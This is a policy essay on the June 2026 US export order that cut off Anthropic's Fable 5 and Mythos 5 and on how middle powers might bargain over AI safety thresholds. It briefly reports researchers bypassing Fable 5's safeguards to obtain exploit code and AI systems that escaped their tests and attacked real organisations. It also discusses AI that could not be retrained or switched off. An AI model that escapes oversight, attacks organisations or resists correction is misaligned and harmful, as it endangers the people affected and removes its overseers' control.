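In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its model with exceptional hacking abilities, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included India, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

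A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a small number of Glasswing partners and had fewer safeguards. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department's order required Anthropic to have a licence to provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

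The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

| Date | Event | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5), a few vetted partners (Mythos 5) |
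| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order | No customers anywhere |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts listed organisations | Approved American organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access, a day after the department withdraws the order | The public (Fable 5), approved American organisations (Mythos 5) |

The exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its partners abroad, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

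The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an American official said that the administration had first tried without success to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic responded that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models.

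The US government reached level 5 on the five-level scale, at least for a few weeks, because it decided whether a developer could keep offering a model. It objected to the safeguards and didn't ask Anthropic to redraw a threshold. No government outside the United States has come close to this level in any of the cases so far.

OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, offering it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy writes that Washington "barred" a public release, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described a request. OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as binding, because the order to Anthropic had come two weeks earlier. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July.

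Accounts also differ on how much the order to Anthropic covered. The letter's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could include the older Mythos Preview, but Anthropic applied the order only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its invitation to join Glasswing. The Next Web takes that invitation to have been for the Preview, whereas the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5. If The Next Web is right, Anthropic may have been more cautious with a European agency than the order required.

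### How an export rule reached cloud customers

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

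Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

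Cloud customers are harder to fit into these rules. A bank in Toronto that uses Fable 5 sends questions over the internet and gets answers, while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commerce Department treated this access itself as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order's legal basis plausible overall but doubts the part that treats remote access as an export.

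The department could argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules don't treat giving foreigners a compiled program as a controlled release, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to settle the question.

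The order's doubtful legal basis gave other governments little protection, because Anthropic obeyed the same evening and negotiated instead of suing. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality next time, Washington could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers. Such an order would cause fewer complaints at home and could last longer.

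### What this does to a threat of refusal

Suppose American models add $2 billion a year to the economy of Country M, from the worked example, and the best freely available model would provide 90% of that. Banning American models would cost M $200 million a year. If the free model provided only half the benefit, a ban would cost M $1 billion a year. The developer, which stands to lose $400 million, would then have more reason to doubt that M would impose one.

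Washington could impose the same loss on M before M had a substitute running. The developer would lose M's $400 million then too, so it would have a reason to lobby for M's access, much as Anthropic worked to get its models back.

There is no sign that Washington issued the order of June 2026 to punish anyone abroad. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that it was certainly not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and the fact that Anthropic's own foreign staff lost access supports this. But allies had no special claim to access. Chatham House had warned nine days earlier that alignment with a superpower would not guarantee access in a crisis. Britain then lobbied for an exemption, but a source cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* said it had "zero chance" of getting one. Access returned for everyone once Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled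 their dispute.

### Four scenarios and the Chinese alternative

How much a state loses by refusing American models depends on what else it can use. Winter-Levy's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes four futures that combine fast or slower progress with a large or small gap between the best models and cheaper ones. It defines "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large gap. The combinations for the other three are inferred from their names, and the last column of the table is inferred from the two variables.

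| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Cost of refusing American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | High and rising |
| Tiered Access | Slower | Large | High but steady |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Low, if the state keeps adopting new free models |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slower | Small | Low |

In Chokepoint World, a few developers have learned to stop rivals from using a model's answers to copy it, and American chip controls keep China behind. Other countries have the most to fear from a badly set threshold in this scenario, and refusing a model would also hurt them most.

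When anyone can download a model nearly as capable as the best American one, a middle power loses little by refusing, but its refusal also achieves less, because a stricter threshold at a single American company would remove little of the danger. The middle power would then need the threshold to cover the makers of open models too, most of them Chinese.

Chinese open-weight models already make refusal easier. A state that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does. In Anthropic's own tests, one of them, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report.

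The gap is wider for advanced hacking, which also matters for defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which might block some of an ordinary customer's requests, so that customer would notice a smaller difference.

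Most governments could run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving a whole economy would take far more chips, and the best ones are American and may need an export licence.

But Chinese models are an awkward substitute in a dispute about safety. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. A government that banned an American model over a loose risk threshold and then moved its ministries to Kimi K3 would struggle to defend the ban on safety grounds. The Chinese alternative is more useful for bargaining over price or access. It also gives Washington a reason for restraint, because American restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns.

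### Tariffs, visas and trade agreements

Washington can also retaliate outside AI. Canada had planned to tax large technology companies, most of them American, at 3% of their revenue from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada dropped it two days later and the talks resumed. Trump still raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35% that August, giving other reasons.

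The first payments would have cost American companies roughly $2 billion in total, as much as a stricter worldwide threshold would cost the single developer in the worked example each year. Canada gave in on the tax within days. It was unusually exposed to American pressure because it sends most of its exports to the United States.

The EU has resisted American pressure better. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under its Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The US Trade Representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named Mistral as a possible target. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act. An official who ordered a developer to move a threshold might now expect to be barred too. The AI Office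 still sent its first requests to AI developers in August 2026.

Smaller states have faced written demands. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that forbids digital services taxes that "discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". Cambodia signed a similar clause the same day. Malaysia also agreed not to discriminate against American digital services, and to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country that endangers "essential U.S. interests". Malaysia also may not require American companies to hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business.

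Washington could use the non-discrimination clause against a safety law. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would apply almost entirely to American and Chinese companies, so Washington could call it discriminatory even if it named no country. The clause on technology could block a demand for a model's weights. A request for test results would be easier to defend, because the developer could supply them without handing over the model.

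It is uncertain whether these clauses bind Malaysia. The signed agreement was to take effect only after both governments had notified each other that their domestic procedures were complete. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which weakened Malaysia's reason for accepting the deal. The text is still evidence of what the US government wants from smaller partners.

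### Products that arrive late or not at all

Companies can pressure a government by keeping products out of its market. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold its AI features from the EU, citing the bloc's competition rules for large platforms, and brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. Also in 2024, Meta withheld its image-handling Llama models from EU companies because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

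When a company releases a product late in a country, it may need the time to comply with a rule rather than be making a threat. It also has an interest in blaming regulators for its own delays. Whatever the reason, users notice what they are missing, so a delay can turn voters against the rule.

Meta has carried out such a threat. When Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring large platforms to pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Google, under the same law, agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. News was worth much less to Meta than to a search engine, so Meta had less to lose by blocking it. A frontier developer would make a similar calculation about a small country that insisted on a stricter worldwide threshold.

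### Whether the cut-off strengthened other states' will to act

Losing access could also make governments more determined to reduce their dependence. In *The Awareness Gap*, an essay written before the cut-off, Leicht doubted that any single event would alert them to the problem. He noted that American limits on chip exports to many countries in January 2025 had drawn no serious public reaction from the leaders affected.

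After the American cut-off of June 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). France's President Macron talked with G7 leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about ways to reach Anthropic's models through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg Government, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the order.

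The evidence from governments' later actions is less clear. In July the European Commission published an action plan to improve its ability to evaluate models and to create secure access to the most advanced ones. The plan is the most direct response, and better evaluation would help the EU to question developers' thresholds. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier, but such contracts take a long time to prepare, so the cut-off probably wasn't the cause. Some governments also began to discuss coalitions.

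Other decisions, such as the EU's entry into Pax Silica in June and the San Francisco Declaration in November, tied governments more closely to Washington. The shock seems to have increased governments' desire for secure access more than their willingness to risk access for safety.

Building an alternative is also expensive. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* reports that Britain has announced a £500 million fund for sovereign AI. If that fund could pay for half of a frontier training run this year, and costs grew by a factor of 2.5, it would pay for a fifth of one next year.

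Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that states without a frontier developer negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models in reserve. A government that had done this could hold out for months in a dispute with a developer over safety reports or test results.

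## Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Even a government that can manage without American models for a few months can't by itself make a developer change a worldwide threshold. Several researchers have therefore proposed that middle powers bargain together. Under one plan, they would set red lines for AI research and punish any country that crossed them, including the United States. Most of the other plans aim to secure access to American models or a fair share of the profits. In 2026 governments also began to discuss joint oversight, but they haven't yet specified where a threshold should lie or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

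### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

In 2025, researchers linked to the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI designed a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

The researchers first considered what a middle power can do while the United States and China race each other. It can't win the race or make either side stop. It could ally itself with one of them and hope that the winner respects its independence, which the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". But this bet also depends on the winner keeping control of its own AI, and the middle power has little influence over that. The researchers concluded that most middle powers would do better to join forces and prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

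Their treaty has four main elements:

- Red lines for AI research and development, each with a response that members agree in advance.
- Trade restrictions. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The researchers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents.
- Rising penalties. A country that continued dangerous research would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
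- Self-defence. Members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, so in extreme cases they could claim a right to defend themselves.

All members would impose each penalty together. Outsiders would know beforehand what penalties a breach would bring, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group.

The treaty also needs a way to check that countries are complying. For this the researchers point to a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. The middle-power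 treaty is meant to create it by pressuring both countries from outside.

This proposal is the most direct attempt to influence whether a developer proceeds (level 5 on the five-level scale). Governments would decide which research a developer could do, so its own thresholds would matter much less. The pressure would fall mainly on the developer's home country, which would then have to restrain the company.

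The researchers expect the coalition to grow because each new member would make the trade restrictions more expensive for countries outside it. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining. But they acknowledge that this depends on starting early, because a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept even complete isolation for a chance at total victory.

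### Which states could bring it into force

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population (roughly 1.66 billion of about 8.3 billion people). Until then, a country could sign without having to restrict trade or provoke Washington. The table uses approximate shares for 2026, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both conditions |
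|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | 21% | 6% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

Rich countries can meet the GDP condition without help, but the EU and the five other rich countries in the table have only about 760 million people, 900 million too few. India could fill that gap alone. Without India, China or the United States, they would need at least four more countries, because Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria together have fewer than 800 million people, and adding Brazil brings the total to about 1 billion. So the coalition could do without India, but replacing it would take several large developing states with very different interests.

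The EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves, whether or not GDP is adjusted for differences in local prices. The adjustment lowers the EU's share to about 14% and raises India's to about 8%. But India signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it would be a surprising founder of a treaty that threatens Americans with an embargo.

The two conditions also measure a coalition's size rather than its control over anything developers need. In a separate defence of its draft, MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. A coalition of the EU and India would have ASML's machines but not Taiwan's factories or South Korea's memory chips. Taiwan and South Korea have less than 1% of the world's population, so adding them would do little to meet the conditions, even though they could hurt developers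 most.

The members' markets would not be enough either. If the EU and India supplied 21% of the $20 billion annual profit of the developer in the worked example, losing them would cost it $4.2 billion a year, over twice the cost of a stricter worldwide threshold. But the treaty would require an end to work on superintelligence, and a developer might expect that to cost far more. If it expected to lose half its profit, it would rather lose the two markets. The treaty therefore needs its penalties against the home country, which would make the American government an opponent.

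### Whether a coalition would hold together

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan for being honest about what it would take to stop superintelligence from outside, but calls the plan "an outright impossible sell".

#### Rewards for leaving

Leicht's first reason is that members would gain a lot by defecting. Suppose Country M loses $1 billion a year by giving up American models, as in the earlier example with the weaker free substitute. If the coalition prevented a catastrophe, M would be protected whether or not it was still a member. As long as M expected the others to continue without it, it would save $1 billion a year by leaving. Washington could also offer M a lower tariff or early access to new models for leaving, or threaten it alone if it stayed.

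In an online discussion, one of the plan's designers admitted that its first version had not dealt with this kind of pressure, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. A penalty of more than $1 billion a year would cancel M's gain, but it would also make M more reluctant to sign.

The designer's better reply was that members would need to be deeply convinced of the danger. Leaders would be hard to bribe if they thought that even the best outcome of superintelligence was their own state's absorption by an all-powerful United States. Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, also appeals to national interest in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, arguing that no country gains from building AI that could wipe out humanity. Leicht acknowledges that some safety advocates see preventing extinction as any small country's first priority, but says that "no one's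 gotten very far in selling it".

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments can be persuaded to believe. If most leaders believed that superintelligence threatened their state's survival, a tariff cut would seem a poor reason to defect from the coalition. Governments have not acted as if they believe this so far, and several joined American supply-chain groups in the same year as the June cut-off.

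#### No way to step back

Leicht also objects that the plan has "no off-ramps". A member that had helped to embargo the United States could not easily repair the relationship if the coalition failed. A superpower under sanctions could escape them by accepting the verification system, but it is less clear how the members could back out.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement lists procedures for amending the agreement, settling disputes and withdrawing in an orderly way, alongside sanctions and a last-resort right to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence. The middle powers could copy the withdrawal procedure, but an easier exit would also make it easier for Washington to persuade members to leave.

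#### Retaliation

Leicht sees no way that an American government would let other countries decide its AI policy, because it considers AI strategically essential and defying foreigners is popular with voters. He expects even a Democratic administration to have little enthusiasm for European rules on American companies. He adds that foreign regulation works best when mid-level officials settle it quietly, before presidents and voters take an interest, and that this is no longer possible with AI.

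A coalition of rich democracies would be especially exposed to American retaliation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Europe as structurally dependent on the United States in trade, finance, energy and payment systems. If Europe restricted American AI services, the US government could retaliate in any of these areas.

The plan relies partly on members sharing the burden. They could, for example, compensate whichever country the United States singled out. But it is much easier to compensate a country for lost exports than for lost military protection, since a payment from the European Union could not replace American troops in South Korea.

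If economic pressure fails, the designers hope that severe measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. Few governments would sign a trade agreement on that understanding, and those that most need American protection would probably be the last to sign.

#### Harm to the safety cause

Leicht thinks merely promoting such a plan does damage. In the United States, opponents can dismiss any safety rule as "European-style" or as an attempt to regulate Americans without their consent. In middle powers, ministers may distrust advisers who want them to use scarce bargaining power on a global mission. Those advisers would then have less influence over other matters, such as defences against AI-assisted crime, where Leicht thinks they could do more good.

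Leicht argues this from his knowledge of the politics and does not measure the effect. Events since January are mixed evidence for his view. In September President Trump told the UN that the United States rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI, the kind of hostility Leicht warned of. But in November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited in a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. These voters may not have wanted an international treaty, but foreign campaigns for one did not stop AI from becoming an issue that hurt the president's party.

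Leicht does accept that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He thinks using it would be economic suicide, but that desperate governments might try anyway if the next few years go badly for them. He also allows that middle powers could one day influence AI development if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

### Helping Washington in return for restraint

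Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposes that middle powers help the United States beat China and demand something in return. Davidson expects superintelligence to make the United States so dominant that it could produce 99% of the world's output.

In the first stage, middle powers would try to stay strong while AI advances. They would ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. To make cutting them off expensive, they could host data centres, become large customers and invest in the developers. They would back these requests by threatening to supply China instead, which has the safety drawbacks already described.

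Davidson also suggests kill switches as a drastic guarantee for later. They would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise of access, and are meant to protect allies even after the United States no longer needs their chips. Washington would have to accept a permanent foreign threat to some of its most valuable infrastructure, which is hard to imagine unless it was desperate for those chips.

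The second stage is a precaution in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become much richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks it might accept these terms because conquering allies is not an important American goal.

The promise would also be extremely hard to guarantee. It would bind the United States only if the country could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a more powerful one or destroy its data centres. Davidson concedes that this could amount to handing political and military power to AI permanently. To verify the promise, inspectors would need to know not only how the developer had trained the model but also whether the people and other AI systems on the American side could overpower it, which Davidson compares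 to predicting the winner of a civil war.

Middle powers could start with smaller requests, such as asking to see the specifications for how models used by the American government should behave, and arguing that powerful military AI should obey international law. Davidson wants them to begin now because they will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. Some of these requests might also suit the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure governments that fear its AI, lists writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications as one option.

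Access to these specifications would be influence at level 2 (disclosure and procedure). Requiring developers to treat the subjugation of other countries as a risk with its own threshold would be level 3. Neither would change how much help a model may give with a biological weapon before its developer must act. Davidson's proposed pause in AI development would be level 5.

The safeguard in the second stage could also give middle powers less reason to press for that pause. A government that trusted American AI never to attack it would have less to fear from rapid progress. But it would still be exposed to an accident or a loss of control, because the safeguard depends on the AI behaving as its developer intended.

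### Trading factories for access

Instead of the treaty, Leicht proposes a bargain that both sides want. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and could even lead. Leicht told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that the aim should be supply chains across the whole alliance, with each country doing what it is good at.

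His essay *Alliance Engine* applies this to manufacturing. American developers would supply the models, and Europe would supply factories, industrial data and expertise, as well as sites and power for data centres that are hard to build in the United States. Each side would need the other, so neither could easily cheat.

Caffarra, an economist with long experience of competition cases, argues in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this bargain would deepen Europe's dependence by moving it from the cloud into the factory. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she rejects three assumptions behind the bargain: that it is a simple trade between partners with different strengths, that Europe would get a fair share of the profits, and that a contract could secure that share.

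Caffarra argues that a factory can choose among suppliers before it adopts an American model, but leaving becomes expensive once the model is connected to its machines, designs, prices and customer records. The supplier can then raise its price or worsen its terms, and a contract helps only until circumstances change. She points to app stores as a warning. Two stores serve about two million apps, so the stores could set the terms even though they needed apps to sell.

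For example, suppose it would cost a factory €6 million to replace its AI supplier, and the new contract would last three years. The existing supplier could raise its price by almost €2 million a year before the factory would save money by switching. If the factory kept its data in a form that other models could use and regularly tested a second supplier, switching might cost only €600,000, and the limit on the price increase would fall to €200,000 a year.

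Caffarra's objection is therefore strongest when integration means that one company supplies both the model and the computers it runs on. She notes that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with American ones, which gives European firms an alternative if they remain able to use it. She would prefer Europe to build its own computing infrastructure. That would be slow and expensive, but it would improve Europe's outside option whether or not Europe signed a deal.

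Caffarra also rejects the name "middle power" for Europe, because it casts Europe as inferior and in need of favours. Weder di Mauro (2026), an economist writing in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, finds the label puzzling too, since Europe's economy is ten times the size of Canada's and comparable to those of the United States and China. Europe's size matters for thresholds because the EU has enough customers to make a credible demand alone, as the worked example showed. But its size would help it less if its factories could not run without American models.

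Leicht and Caffarra disagree about who profits from AI and who can cut off whom. Neither asks developers for a stricter threshold, though either strategy could affect Europe's ability to ask for one later. Leicht's plan would make developers value Europe more as a partner, but European firms would lose more from a ban. Caffarra's plan would make a ban less painful, but developers with little business in Europe would have less to lose by refusing a stricter threshold.

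According to guywj's blog post *The Future's Not Set*, Judith Dada proposed in The Economist after the June cut-off that middle powers combine their chokepoints, energy, data and talent to bargain for frontier models. Brookings is more cautious, arguing that middle powers can't match American or Chinese AI individually but can keep some freedom of choice by working together. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers what a group of democracies could contribute to a joint frontier effort: European industry and money, British and Canadian researchers, Japanese and South Korean chip technology, and computing sites in Australia, Canada and Norway. He warns that the group would lack an existing frontier developer and could fall apart if any member left.

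If a joint developer succeeded, the governments behind it would directly control one set of thresholds, since they could write those thresholds into its founding rules. They would also count as its home governments, which companies are supposed to consult under the Seoul commitments. But other developers would keep their own thresholds, and might cite the new competitor as a reason to loosen them.

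### What governments have proposed

#### Red lines at the UN

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former politicians, launched a call for AI red lines at the UN General Assembly. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit. The call gave examples but left the choice to governments. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

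The signatories could bring attention and expertise but had no market or supply to withhold. Leicht argues that most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of the call, and that the UN can do little against the wishes of a major power. Supporters respond that an existing list of red lines would be useful once a crisis made governments willing to act. Something like such a crisis happened in the summer of 2026, when AI systems escaped their tests and attacked real organisations, but it led only to a general statement.

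Twenty countries issued that statement at the UN on 22 September 2026. They included Canada, Germany, Ireland, Finland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement addresses thresholds more directly than most diplomatic texts, but it does not define them or specify what states would do after they met.

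The seven named countries have about 9% of the world's GDP and under 4% of its population. If they also supplied 9% of the developer's profit in the worked example, the developer would lose slightly less from a ban by all seven, even if the ban were certain, than from a stricter worldwide threshold. The other thirteen would add to the loss, but the signatories don't threaten a ban in their statement. Trump rejected international control of AI on the same day, so they can't expect the US government to impose their standards on American companies.

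#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed an international "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, discussed a safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). When reporters asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts internationally, he suggested that it was not. On 3 December he said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

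The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial regulators and recommends standards, but it can't legally bind its members. Its standards affect large banks because the governments that supervise those banks, including the US government, apply them at home. An AI board could work the same way if the United States joined. Otherwise, its members would have to enforce a threshold through their own markets, most of which are small.

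Canada has little leverage over developers by itself, as its quick retreat over the technology tax showed. The EU would add much more, and the open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asks European leaders to back the Canadian board. If they did, the board could recommend a risk threshold, and the AI Office could cite it when questioning a developer's own threshold. So far, public descriptions of the board do not include a threshold or a penalty.

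#### The EU's push for a global pact

The European Commission can back its diplomacy with the strongest enforcement powers, because it can already fine developers and restrict their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the EU was pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. According to Uuk's summary, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

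Congress could require American developers to meet a common standard, but Trump could veto the law. A formal treaty would need his support and that of two-thirds of the Senate. The Commission therefore needs either Trump, who rejects international control of AI, or enough Republicans to override his veto. It might have more success with a standard for testing or incident reports, which the US could adopt without accepting a foreign limit on what its companies may build.

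The EU has not publicly linked the pact to access to its market. It could offer to treat compliance with a shared threshold as compliance with the AI Act, which would reduce developers' paperwork, or threaten to restrict models that exceed the threshold. Either would require the Commission to propose a threshold first, and the reported plans don't include one.
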